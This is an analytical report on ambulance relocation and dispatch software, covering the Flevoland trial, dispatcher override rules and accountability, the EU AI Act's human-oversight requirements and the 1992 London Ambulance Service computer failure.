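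The minimum benefit may explain the improvement, and simulation gives this some support. According to a 2017 article in Computable, van Barneveld's doctoral research found that the first few relocations bring a significant gain, while frequent repositioning can stop helping or even worsen response times. But the trial can't isolate the effect of the minimum benefit, because the team also switched from the coverage rule to the penalty heuristic between those two stages.

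Performance slipped in the second half of the trial. Van Buuren and colleagues attribute this to more urgent calls and fewer relocations. The second explanation doesn't fit the drop between weeks 42 and 44, because relocations rose slightly, from 353 to 360, while late arrivals rose from 17 to 27. A difference of ten late arrivals between two such short periods could easily be due to chance.

For the same reason, the trial provides little evidence about which method is better. The two coverage-rule stages had 44 late arrivals in 1,264 calls and the two penalty-heuristic stages had 39 in 1,301, a difference that a single bad night could explain.

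### How dispatchers and crews reacted

Some dispatchers disliked the idea of the tool at first because they thought it would tell them how to do their work. Van Buuren and colleagues report that these dispatchers came to see it as support over the following weeks and in the end rated their experience as very good. The recommendations often matched what the dispatchers would have done anyway. When a recommendation went against their intuition, they tried it and agreed afterwards that it was better than their old way of working.

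That last judgement is hard for a dispatcher to make, because she never sees what would have happened if she had left the ambulance where it was. Her approval is good evidence that she found the recommendation reasonable, but much weaker evidence that it led to faster responses.

Other benefits were easier for the dispatcher to judge. When several incidents happen at once, her first duty is to pass medical information to the crews, which leaves little time to think about the ambulances that are still free. The software could propose a move almost instantly. The map also helped by showing all the available ambulances in one view. Previously, dispatchers sometimes could not tell where an ambulance was or what it was doing.

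Dispatchers also adjusted for factors the tool did not account for. If it proposed moving a crew near the end of its shift, they sent another ambulance from the same base whose crew had more time left. The software chose the destination and the dispatcher chose the crew, which is a sensible division of labour. Overtime did not increase during the trial.

Crews did not see the arrows but had some influence over them. Their complaints led the researchers to introduce the minimum benefit, and relocations then became so rare that some crews asked whether the trial had ended early. Aris reports that an awards jury later praised the project for overcoming ambulance staff's resistance to relocating. It is as accurate to say that the researchers gave way to that resistance, since crews moved about 18% less often between the second and fourth stages than before the tool arrived.

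The jury also credited the project with saving lives. It may have, but the trial recorded arrival times and did not track patient outcomes.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The trial had no parallel control group. All of Flevoland used the tool at the same time, so the only comparison is with the same region earlier in the year.

The share of urgent calls reached on time had also been rising for years, from 92% in 2010 to 94% in 2014, or roughly one percentage point every two years. On that trend, 95% in 2015 would not have been surprising, but the trend is too slow to explain a jump from 94.4% to 97.2% within a few weeks of switching on the arrows.

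Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the jump. If every call had an independent 5.6% chance of a late arrival, twelve weeks would usually produce between 121 and 167 late arrivals, but there were only 83. Late arrivals cluster on busy nights and in bad weather, so the true range is wider, though probably not wide enough to include 83.

The season is a more serious problem, because the trial ran from the end of August to mid-December, while the baseline covers January to August. If Flevoland's ambulances are normally faster in autumn, part of the improvement would have happened without the tool. Figures for the same weeks of 2014 would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

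Duncan Blank, who headed the dispatch centre, wrote in a letter printed with the paper that the results came "despite a significant growth in call volume compared to last year". Total calls did grow by 3.4% in 2015, but high-urgency calls, the only ones that count towards the target, fell by 6.5%, from 11,006 to 10,288. This makes the comparison with 2014 doubtful. It doesn't undermine the comparison within 2015, because urgent calls were about 11% more frequent during the trial than before it.

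Another difficulty is that the dispatchers received a better map, a rule obliging them to act on the arrows, and the attention of researchers along with the recommendations. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Efficient Planning of Ambulance Services*, van Buuren (2018) recalls spending a great deal of time in the Flevoland control room and thanks the staff for pointing out deployments that were hard to explain. Dispatchers with only the new map might have achieved some of the gain. A service that buys the software without the rule, or without a developer on site, may get a different result.

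Crews were on strike during the last three stages. They evidently kept answering emergencies, but the strike delayed the transfer of data by several months, so the researchers could adjust the minimum benefit only once. It is unknown whether striking crews also resisted relocations. If they did, the dispute as well as the software may have contributed to the fall from 480 moves to 353.

Finally, the people who assessed the tool had designed it. In the same acknowledgements, van Buuren thanks van Barneveld, who developed the penalty heuristic, for analysing the trial's data, and Jagtenberg, who developed the coverage rule, for analysing the feedback with him. Van Buuren and his co-author van der Mei also co-founded Stokhos, the company that later sold the software, which the paper discloses in its biographical notes. The arrival times came from GGD Flevoland's own records, so these ties don't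 make them wrong. The accounts of what dispatchers felt are more open to bias, because dispatchers gave their opinions to people they knew and, judging by the acknowledgements, got on well with.

The tool probably helped. Late arrivals halved in the first stage, before the strike, and van Buuren and colleagues know of no other change in policy or operations that year. It is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the calculation.

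### Variation, compliance and trust

One of the paper's conclusions is that "all dispatchers work in a consistent way", but nobody measured this. The researchers had no baseline for variation and did not compare individual dispatchers during the trial.

The claim rests on the rule and on an observation that every relocation dispatchers ordered matched one the software had proposed. That observation leaves out the proposals dispatchers ignored. If one dispatcher ignores 5% of proposals and another ignores 30%, every move they order can still match a proposal, but the vehicles will be distributed quite differently across the region on their shifts.

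Dispatcher compliance is almost as unclear. The paper reports that the control room followed all the proposals in the first stage. It gives no percentage for the other three stages, and says elsewhere that dispatchers had to ignore some proposals because of working-hours law. The software recorded both its proposals and the moves dispatchers entered, so compliance should have been fairly easy to count for each dispatcher.

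There are no figures on crew compliance. The number of relocations doesn't show how soon a crew set off or whether it argued first. The live feed of vehicle positions could have been used to measure how soon crews set off.

The evidence on trust consists of the dispatchers' overall rating and a sentence in Blank's letter saying that they had gained confidence in the tool. Their use of the tool is weak evidence of trust, because they were ordered to use it. Van Buuren and colleagues write that the tool improved communication among ambulance teams, but they give no measurement or example. Nobody asked the crews whether they thought better or worse of a dispatcher who followed the tool's arrows.

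### Flevoland after the trial

GGD Flevoland decided to keep the software, as Computable reported in September 2016, and still has it. The service signed a new 48-month contract with Stokhos in April 2025, according to its procurement notice *Dynamisch Ambulance Management Systeem* (December 2025). By the time the contract expires, the control room will have used the tool for more than twelve years.

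According to the notice, the tool now uses records of past calls and current traffic, whereas the trial version estimated demand from the number of inhabitants.

A service that keeps renewing a contract presumably finds the product useful. According to the notice, public consultations in 2021 and 2024 found no comparable product. But GGD Flevoland wanted software in Dutch that was proven in daily operation and already had working links to its mapping system, which favoured the existing supplier.

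Response times have worsened since 2015. Ambulances reached 95.7% of urgent calls within 15 minutes in 2019, 94% in 2020 and 93.5% in 2021, according to *Jaarverslag 2021 RAVs Gooi en Vechtstreek en Flevoland* (2022), the joint annual report of the ambulance services RAV Flevoland and neighbouring RAV Gooi en Vechtstreek. Provincie Flevoland's *Ambulance aanrijtijden* (2024) puts the share at 92% in 2023, the same as in 2010, five years before control room staff first saw the arrows, and at a little over 93% in 2024.

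This doesn't mean that the tool stopped working, because ambulances became slower across the Netherlands. The provincial government notes that almost no region now meets the 95% target. Van Wijnen (2021), in *AI laat de juiste ambulance uitrukken*, reports that the Dutch healthcare regulator attributed the 2020 decline to staff shortages and sick leave during the pandemic.

A comparison with the rest of the country is fairer and looks slightly favourable. Flevoland was about one point ahead of the national average in 2014 and 2.4 points ahead in 2021. But the 2014 figures are rounded to whole points, so the lead that year may have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points.

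Results from the neighbouring region, Gooi en Vechtstreek, are a reason for caution about crediting the software. That region was also using it by July 2018, as Computable reported at the time. In September 2020 the two regions merged their control rooms, and they now spread about 30 ambulances over nine bases as if they were a single region, according to Regio Gooi en Vechtstreek's *Mededeling onderzoeksopdracht coop RAV FLGV* (2022). In 2021 Gooi en Vechtstreek reached 91.9% of urgent calls on time, less than a point above the national average. The same control room was thus producing results 1.6 points apart in two neighbouring areas. Roads, distances and base locations can evidently affect results as much as the software could reasonably be expected to.

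### Selling relocation to other control rooms

Before the Flevoland trial, van Buuren and colleagues knew of only one company, Optima, that had put real-time relocation methods into use, and Optima kept the details of its product confidential. Most of the evidence came from simulations and still does. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Ambulance Routing and Location Problems* (2020) cites a simulation for Vienna in which a relocation and dispatch method cut the average response time by 12.89%.

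Relocating ambulances can help less in practice than in simulations. A patient's wait includes the questions on the phone and the time the crew needs to get moving, and relocation shortens neither. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (2026) includes both delays, estimated from a service's historical data, and its tests show that leaving them out can greatly exaggerate the value of relocation. If a village is 13 minutes' drive from a base, a model that counts only driving treats an ambulance at that base as covering the village within a 15-minute target. With three minutes added for the call and the crew's preparation, the ambulance takes 16 minutes, so moving it to that base does not bring the village within the target.

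Stokhos set out to sell its tool more widely. In April 2017, Computable reported plans for a trial in the German region of Nordhausen, but no results appear to have followed. Skipr reported in an undated article, *datasciencesysteem kan aanrijtijden ambulances verbeteren*, that four Dutch regions had bought the system. Stokhos's director, Vincent van den Brekel, called the results there positive but gave no figures.

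Even so, sales were slow. Van den Brekel told van Wijnen that the company had been working on a problem that was not the control room's first priority. Dispatchers worried most about sending the right ambulance to an incident, and second about where to park the idle ones. Stokhos redesigned the product around a map resembling an air traffic controller's radar. The map shows which ambulance could go to a heart attack and whether the next one would still reach another emergency in time.

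The redesign ties relocation to assignment, a decision dispatchers already care about. An arrow shows a move to make now for a benefit that may never become visible. The new map shows the dispatcher, as she makes an assignment, the gap it will leave. Van den Brekel said dispatchers would become "care traffic controllers", which suggests a rise in status, but the phrase is sales language and there is no sign that anyone has asked the crews for their view.

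### Brabant and Zeeland

Services in the south of the Netherlands have since bought a different tool. Their earlier working practices resembled Flevoland's. *Informatie over proces inzetvoorstel (IV) en voorwaard scheppend (VWS)*, which describes those practices for the procurement, lists "experience" and "insight" among the things a dispatcher uses to decide where ambulances should wait. In the Midden-West Brabant region, dispatchers tried to keep five emergency ambulances free. If more became available, they covered Waalwijk first, then Moerdijk, Gilze and Etten-Leur. Beyond that, dispatchers judged for themselves what made a good spread.

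Crews there were already used to moving, and under stricter conditions than in the Flevoland trial. A relocated crew stayed at its new location until it received another job or had only thirty minutes of its shift left. Some crews would not see their home base all day, so they were instructed to bring their own food and drink. Dispatchers could also ask a crew to take a particular motorway so that it would cover a larger area on the way. In such a service, a relocation tool changes where the instructions come from, whereas crews in a service with fixed bases would have to get used to relocation itself.

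In *AI Tool voor de regionale meldkamer* (2022), the ambulance services RAV Brabant MWN, RAV Brabant Zuidoost and Witte Kruis Zeeland asked suppliers how they could prove that a tool improved performance, how to compare the old situation with the new, and how long the improvement would take to peak. Six companies from the Netherlands and Belgium responded. The tender that followed, *AI Tool RAV* (2023), valued the contract at €1.2 million.

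SafetyCT, one of the suppliers, states that the tool is now in place in Zeeland and all three Brabant regions. The ambulance service RAV Brabant MWN mentions an AI tool for assigning ambulances among the new initiatives in its budget paper, *Kadernota Begroting 2026* (2025). Neither source gives before-and-after response times, so the services' question about proof still has no public answer.

During the consultation, a supplier asked whether the dispatcher's screen should always show the calculation behind a recommendation, or only while the services were introducing and checking the tool. RAV Brabant MWN, RAV Brabant Zuidoost and Witte Kruis Zeeland replied in *AI Tool voor de regionale meldkamer* (2023) that showing it was a matter of users' trust and should eventually become unnecessary. That treats the calculation as reassurance for beginners, but an experienced dispatcher can use it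 to check whether the recommendation already allows for what she has just heard on the radio.

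## Deciding when a dispatcher may overrule the tool

A dispatcher who notices that a recommendation ignores a closed bridge can overrule it only if her service lets her. The service can treat the software's recommendations as advice, tell dispatchers to follow them unless they state a reason not to, let the software act unless someone stops it, or let it act with no veto.

The choice of when a dispatcher may overrule the tool matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose the software recommends moving the spare ambulance from a busy town to a quiet village. Ten minutes after it leaves, a man in the town has a cardiac arrest and no ambulance is near.

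### Who answers for the empty town

If the software only advises, the dispatcher is responsible for the decision because she made it. Most control-room software works this way. In ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Behind the scenes*, a Canberra dispatcher says of the system that tracks the city's ambulances that "it doesn't make the decision for you". Copenhagen has a slightly stricter rule for software that monitors calls for signs of cardiac arrest. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that a dispatcher who gets an alert has to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. She may then disregard the alert, and she remains "in charge and responsible at all times".

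A tool that only advises keeps dispatchers practised at making decisions, provided they reach their own decision before accepting its recommendation. It does little to make decisions consistent between dispatchers, since one may accept nearly every recommendation and another almost none.

Under the second rule, which Flevoland used in its trial, the dispatcher follows the tool unless she has a reason that the service accepts. The managers who imposed the rule should then be responsible for the empty town if she followed the recommendation, and she is responsible for her exceptions. She gets less practice at placing ambulances from scratch and more at spotting information the software lacks. Her reasons also help the developer. Forty entries about crews near the end of a shift, for example, show which data to add. But typing a reason takes time, and she has the least time when several incidents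 are running at once. A service that wants honest overrides should let her enter the reason afterwards.

The third rule treats a dispatcher's failure to object as consent. The software might send the instruction to the crew after thirty seconds unless she cancels it. If she was on the radio to someone else, the log will still record that she let the ambulance leave town. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had the time and the information to object. In a centre with forty assignments an hour, watching every thirty-second countdown would take twenty minutes of each hour. She can use her judgment only on what she notices before the countdown ends, and her main skill becomes monitoring the software.

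If a dispatcher cannot overrule the tool, responsibility moves to the service and perhaps the supplier, because nobody can reasonably blame her for a decision she could not change. Crews may blame her anyway if they hear the decision from her over the radio. She also loses the practice she will need when the software fails, as the London Ambulance Service's did in 1992.

Automatic action is easier to defend for a step that needs little judgement. According to The Jewish Press (2022), the dispatch systems of Israel's police, fire and ambulance services can now request help from one another automatically, which staff previously had to do themselves. This saves a phone call, and dispatchers can still be allowed to call a unit back.

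A service can use different rules for different decisions. Requiring dispatchers to give a reason for overruling the tool does little harm when they are deciding where an idle crew should wait, but it could delay help when they are choosing an ambulance for a patient who isn't breathing.

### Israeli dispatchers and difficult events

Whatever the rule, dispatchers decide in practice how much they use a tool. Magen David Adom, Israel's national ambulance service, introduced an automatic system for assigning ambulances in 2018. *Emergency Vehicle Dispatchers' use of an Automatic Assignment System* (Moshe, 2022) describes an analysis of the service's records of real assignments, which looked for what made dispatchers more or less likely to rely on the system in a given event.

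*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), which appears to be the published version of that research, reports that dispatchers used the system less as events became more complex, accepting its help in simple cases and choosing vehicles by hand in difficult ones. The abstract does not give the size of the effect. The result is awkward for buyers of such systems, because help with difficult events is a large part of what they are paying for.

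One explanation for why dispatchers overrule the tool is misplaced distrust. A dispatcher who can't see how the software reached its answer may rely on her own judgement when a mistake would be serious, even though computers are good at comparing many vehicles at once. *Between Compliance and Complexity* tends to support this explanation, describing transparency and trust as critical to the success of such systems.

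The other explanation is that the dispatchers were right. In complex events, important facts often never reach the software. The caller may have given the wrong road, or nobody may know yet how many people are in the second car. Complexity also takes many forms. In *What Makes Emergency Ambulance Command and Control Complex?*, Wong, Hayes and Moore compared two control centres in New Zealand using 38 factors that earlier research on their dispatchers had identified. A program based on distance and vehicle type would miss many such complications.

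Evidence that the software gets worse in complex events does not show that dispatchers should overrule it, because they presumably get worse too. Suppose the software is right in 95% of simple events and 70% of complex ones. A dispatcher who is right in 80% of complex events when choosing by hand does well to take over, but one who is right in only 60% would make ten fewer correct assignments in every hundred by doing so. A record of how often the dispatcher used the system would look the same in both cases.

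Heavy use in simple events isn't good evidence of trust. When the only free ambulance is two minutes away, the dispatcher will choose the one the software recommends, and accepting the recommendation may just be the quickest way to enter that choice. A service could test this by asking dispatchers to choose vehicles for a sample of past events before seeing the recommendations. Reviewers could then compare the dispatchers' choices and the software's recommendations with what the crews found at the scene.

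If dispatchers overrule the tool because they distrust it, training and a clearer display may help. But if they are compensating for information the software lacks, a stricter rule would force them to follow it in the cases it handles worst.

### Why a raw override rate says little

Managers shouldn't judge dispatchers by how often they override the software, because the rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations to each dispatcher, 900 of them right, and every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong one. A dispatcher who overrides 100 times could end up with anywhere from 800 to 1,000 right choices.

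| Dispatcher | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Anna | 50 | 40 | 10 | 930 |
| Beth | 200 | 60 | 140 | 820 |
| Carol | 50 | 20 | 30 | 890 |

Anna and Carol have the same override rate, but Anna does better than the software and Carol does worse. If a dispatcher overrides n recommendations and w of them were wrong, she ends with 900 + w − (n − w) correct decisions, or 900 + 2w − n. She therefore helps only if more than half of the recommendations she overrides were wrong.

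Beth corrects more of the software's mistakes than the other two. Of the recommendations she overrides, 30% were wrong, compared with the 10% expected if she picked at random, so she clearly has some ability to spot errors. But she still loses 80 correct decisions, because the software is right so often that moderate skill isn't enough.

The more accurate the software is, the fewer useful overrides a dispatcher can make. If 990 of 1,000 recommendations were right, a dispatcher who overrode 20 or more could not fix more mistakes than she introduced, even if she caught all ten wrong recommendations.

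In practice, a dispatcher may correctly reject one base and then choose another bad one. If only half of Anna's replacements for wrong recommendations were right, she would finish with 910 instead of 930, and two-thirds of the recommendations she overrode would have to be wrong for her overrides to do as much good as harm. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. Sending a crew to the second-best base may do almost no harm, while sending an ambulance without a paramedic to a patient who needs one may do a great deal.

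To use the calculation, a service has to know which recommendations were right. Arrival times help show this for assignments but seldom for relocations. Experienced reviewers could judge a sample of cases without being told which choice came from the software. The sample should include recommendations that dispatchers accepted, because a log of overrides would not contain the 60 wrong ones that Anna accepted.

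### Following the protocol as protection

Fear of complaints can also keep the override rate low. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 staff at Oslo's medical emergency centre, all nurses or paramedics who both answered calls and decided how urgent each one was. The staff used the Norwegian Index, a set of 39 cards that match symptoms to priorities.

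The cards were designed to support professional judgement, not to replace it. Many staff nevertheless followed them to the letter and sent ambulances that they thought patients did not need. They did so partly because of their training and partly to protect themselves. One said that staff who follow the protocol stay within acceptable limits, so "it becomes your lifeline". Another recalled a supervisor saying that "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance".

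An earlier study of the same centre found that staff recognised 77% of strokes, but that only 16% of the cases they treated as suspected strokes turned out to be strokes. The cards aren't the only cause, because dizziness and confusion are hard to interpret over the phone. Jamtli and colleagues think that following the cards strictly adds to the false alarms, and several of the staff thought so too. False alarms make other patients wait longer when the nearest ambulance is out.

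The same incentive could make advisory software compulsory in practice without anyone changing the rule. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong and the dispatcher's alternative is right, and 1 − p the chance of the reverse. If both mistakes would harm patients equally, she should override when p is above 0.5. Suppose, though, that a wrong override would get her into four times as much trouble as wrongly following the software. To protect herself, she should then override only when p is greater than 4(1 − p), or above 0.8. When p is between 0.5 and 0.8, she therefore has good reason to follow the software even though overriding it would be better for patients on average.

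The Oslo interviews come from one centre, and half of the staff had been in the job for two years or less. The cards also had the backing of the medical profession. New software might offer dispatchers much less protection, especially if crews and managers already doubt it. A dispatcher who made an obvious mistake by following it might be blamed for not thinking.

A service can reduce the imbalance by promising in writing to protect reasonable overrides as much as compliance, and by keeping that promise after a bad outcome. Dispatchers also need to find out how their decisions turned out so they can tell whether their overrides were right. The Oslo staff rarely learned what had been wrong with a patient, and the centre had recently stopped its annual review of each person's calls because of the workload.

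### Explanations on the screen

An explanation might help a dispatcher tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The Copenhagen software alerts dispatchers without showing the confidence level or which part of the conversation triggered the alert. Dispatchers often failed to act on these alerts, and Amann and colleagues suggest that the lack of an explanation and the many false alarms may have contributed.

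There are also arguments against explanations. Some experiments suggest that explanations don't make people more likely to follow a prediction, and that they can make wrong predictions harder to spot, perhaps because people have more to read. Many machine-learning models are also too complicated to inspect directly, so developers explain them with a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The approximation can be wrong for the case the dispatcher is handling. A supplier could also choose explanations that make a poor model look reasonable.

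The coverage rule for relocation can be explained without approximation. The screen could show that sending the ambulance to base C adds 14 percentage points of coverage and sending it to base A adds 10.5, which is the exact comparison the software used to choose. It would not show whether the busy fraction used to calculate both figures was right.

A dispatcher deciding whether to override the software may find a list of its assumptions more useful than its calculations. If the screen shows which ambulances the software lists as available and when their shifts end, she can quickly spot a crew she knows is stuck at a hospital.

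*Towards Designing an Assistant for Semi-Automatic EMS Dispatching* (Reuter-Oppermann, Morana and Hottum, 2017) proposed an assistant that would tell the dispatcher why it had chosen a particular dispatching method and why that method had selected a particular ambulance. For a life-threatening emergency, it would always send the nearest free ambulance, while for a less urgent case it could weigh the patient's wait against delays to others. The researchers hoped that these explanations would increase trust and reduce stress, but the assistant was still at the design stage. Some of the research behind their hopes comes from online shopping, where customers have more time to read explanations than dispatchers do.

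Dispatchers have much less time. Staff at the Welsh critical care hub told Wilson and colleagues that they could ask a colleague the reason for a decision, get a very short answer and challenge it. They expected software to be long-winded and hard to question, and they disliked the idea of it filling the screen with its evidence. They had not used the tool, but their concerns are a reason to test an explanation during a busy shift before relying on it.

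### Choosing which decision to support in Wales

The Welsh study began by asking which decision the software should help with. Wilson and colleagues watched the hub at work for more than 50 hours before settling on a design. The ordinary ambulance service already responds to the 2,000 or so daily calls, so the hub's task is to pick out the 15 or so incidents where a patient needs intensive care before reaching hospital.

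To find those patients, staff first decide whether to open a call's record, based on a single line in a list. They then decide whether to get more information from the scene, usually by listening in on the call or contacting a crew. Finally, they decide whether to send a team. Staff open more than half of the calls but seek information from the scene for fewer than 2% of them.

Sending a team is the decision with the most at stake, but it is hard for a tool to support because it depends on what the clinician hears as well as what is in the record. If a caller reports a choking child and a baby is crying in the background, the clinician will ask whether that baby is the patient. Staff also know which team has faulty equipment and which hospital is short of beds, and they keep much of this in their heads or on paper. They thought that human oversight of a recommendation to send a team would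 be meaningful only if they had reviewed the information from the scene themselves, in which case the tool would save them little work.

The clinician's second decision, whether to leave the case alone, ask for more information or send a team immediately, is hard to automate for a different reason. The service has no clear definition of when an immediate dispatch is justified. A false alarm at this point also takes up several minutes of listening.

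The first decision suits software best. The list holds between 100 and 250 calls, fewer than 50 of which fit on a screen, and staff lose their place whenever something interrupts them. The information is already text in one computer system. A mistaken prompt wastes only a click and a quick look. Clinicians could also correct a few of the software's judgements each shift, but doing this for the later decisions would take far too long. Wilson and colleagues therefore propose a simple score beside each call in the existing list.

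Such a score is easy to override. A clinician who disagrees with a low score can open the call without cancelling anything or giving a reason. But if a score is wrongly low and nobody questions it, the call stays unopened, no one at the hub learns that the patient needed a specialist team, and the miss won't appear in any log of overrides. Staff could guard against this by opening a random sample of low-scoring calls.

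A correct score is also hard to define. Fifteen dispatches a day provide too little data for software to learn much about the other 1,985 calls, and whether a call is worth opening depends on how busy the hub is. The best available standard is the clinicians' own judgement, so a program trained on it may also learn to overlook what they overlook. Their preference for help with the first decision also strongly influenced the choice of design. That preference is a good reason to expect them to use the score, but it doesn't show that software would help patients most at that stage.

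An earlier attempt to shorten the search had failed. Call-takers could flag calls they thought would interest the hub, but they flagged many unsuitable cases and missed many suitable ones, and the service eventually removed the feature. EMRTS's own page, *Algorithmic Assist*, refers to failed "automated flagging systems", whereas Wilson and colleagues describe people doing the flagging. If their account is right, the failure shows how hard suitable cases are to recognise from a call and provides little evidence about software. EMRTS also reports later experiments with scores on simulated call lists, in which well-designed tools supported staff without undermining their control. Because the calls were simulated, the experiments can't show whether more patients would get a specialist team.

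### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, a service will soon have less freedom to choose its own override rule. Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list in Annex III, which appears in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and those that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities for dispatching them.

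Software that recommends which ambulance to send or ranks waiting patients fits that description fairly clearly. Software that recommends where idle ambulances should wait is a less certain case. The entry doesn't mention idle units, and a supplier could argue that parking an ambulance isn't dispatching it. Others could argue that where an ambulance waits largely determines who gets it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on emergency calls and dispatch, which suggests that the entry needs some interpretation.

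Calling a tool "advice only" doesn't automatically take it off the list. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that carry out a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly. A program that corrects the spelling of street names might qualify, but one that recommends which ambulance to send has a much weaker case because it influences the dispatcher's decision.

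Article 14, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, requires developers to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's answer too readily. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

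The Act does not prescribe any of the four override rules. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the setting, but automatic dispatch with no veto would be very hard to reconcile with a power to reverse the output. A tool that acts unless the dispatcher stops it could comply if she had enough time to intervene. A rule that she must follow the tool unless she has a reason not to looks compatible, as long as the accepted reasons are broad enough for her to reject a recommendation she believes is wrong. Advice-only software could still fall short if staff had no training in its weaknesses, or were so afraid of complaints that they never overruled it.

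Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, as the scholarly note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. For a dispatch tool, that assessment could cover which districts will wait longer.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament passed the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The amendments are now in force, and the new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

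Software already in use may have longer to comply. The Act generally does not apply to older systems until their design changes significantly, but it sets a final deadline for those used by public authorities. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written while the postponement was still a proposal, gives that deadline as 2 August 2030. GGD Flevoland's current contract for its relocation tool ends in 2029, so the service may have to choose its next tool before the current one's deadline.

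## The London ambulance system of 1992

At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service took away its control staff's paper records and began sending ambulances solely on a computer's proposals, but it abandoned this arrangement the next afternoon. The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), written in about three months by the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator.

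### Choosing an ambulance on paper

The service covered about 600 square miles and took between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. At the other end, a colleague checked for duplicates and passed the form to the allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of the city.

The allocator did the job other services call dispatching. She chose an ambulance using an "activation box", which held a form for each vehicle with its last known position and status. Someone else then telephoned the ambulance station, or radioed the crew if they were already on the road. The national standard allowed three minutes for all of this.

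The method was slow, and staff had to rely on memory to notice that two callers were reporting the same crash. It also let the station or the crews decide which ambulance went.

### What the software was meant to decide

The service had already abandoned one computer system in 1990, when tests showed that it could not handle the load. The new managers wanted the second system to do far more than the first, and more than any other British emergency service had attempted. Equipment in each ambulance would report its position, and the crew would report their status by pressing a button at each stage of a job. The software would then propose the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance without involving an allocator. Allocators would deal only with the harder cases.

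The design depended on nearly perfect information. If a crew reported three status changes on each job, and each report reached the computer correctly 97% of the time, all three would be correct on about 91% of jobs (0.97³). At 1,500 jobs a day, the computer would have the wrong status for an ambulance at some point during about 130 jobs.

Managers set 8 January 1992 as the start date for the whole system and told bidders that the date was not negotiable. According to the minutes of a June 1991 project meeting, six months was short for work that usually took about eighteen. The winning bid was about £700,000 below the next one.

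The service missed the deadline and introduced the system piece by piece. By the autumn of 1992, staff were taking calls on the computer but still printing them out. They could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override the software's poor proposals. They had good reason to do so, because the software sometimes failed to find the nearest ambulance, and until October an error in a formula made it overlook every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

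On 26 October the service removed most of these safeguards at once.

| | Before 26 October | On 26 and 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Screens, printed calls and activation boxes | Screens only |
| Who sent the ambulance | An allocator, who could override the software | A call-taker if it was within 11 minutes, otherwise an allocator |
| Area | One of three divisions | All of London |
| Working group | Allocator with a radio operator and a dispatcher | Allocators separated from radio operators and from the staff who corrected errors |
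| Talking to crews | By radio when needed | As little as possible |

A person still formally accepted each of the system's proposals, but staff had almost no veto in practice because they had lost most of the means of telling whether a proposal was wrong. The service also knew of 81 unresolved faults, two of which it had classed as serious enough to stop the system from working in live operation.

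### How the errors multiplied

Staff coped early in the morning, when there were few calls. As the day got busier, errors in the recorded positions and statuses of ambulances built up faster than staff could correct them. The software sent several ambulances to one incident, or failed to send the closest one. It could not propose a free ambulance if the crew's last message had not got through, so it had fewer vehicles to choose from and its next choices were worse.

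Each mismatch also produced an exception message, a warning that staff had to clear. Uncleared messages generated more messages. The computer put incidents that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list if it had not received the full sequence of button presses. As the lists grew, entries scrolled off the top of the screen and the computer slowed down. At one point staff emptied the exception queue to speed it up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

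People who had been waiting too long for an ambulance rang again. There were already too few call-takers, so new emergencies queued behind callers asking where their ambulance was. The average wait for an answer reached about ten minutes on the first day.

Two days after the launch, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry's figures contradict that explanation. On each of the two days, the service carried fewer emergency patients than on an average day that October, and after the inquiry team adjusted for repeated calls, the number of calls was only 6% above average. The delays caused most of the apparent surge.

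The inquiry team drew these links in a diagram but did not estimate how much each contributed. The best evidence about the original cause is a comparison of the two days with the weeks before and after. The software worked in the same way before and during the breakdown. Before 26 October, when staff used printed calls and chose the ambulances themselves, the service had managed with variable success. It managed reasonably well after returning to that method on the afternoon of the 27th. The system had wrong ambulance positions and statuses throughout, and these errors became unmanageable when staff could no longer correct them.

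This comparison can't show which safeguard mattered most, because the service removed them all on the same morning. The service also added call-takers afterwards, which would have helped in any case. But the comparison supports Finkelstein and Dowell's reading in *A Comedy of Errors*. They at first thought that everything had gone wrong, but later saw a "systemic failure", in which ordinary faults combine to bring down the whole system.

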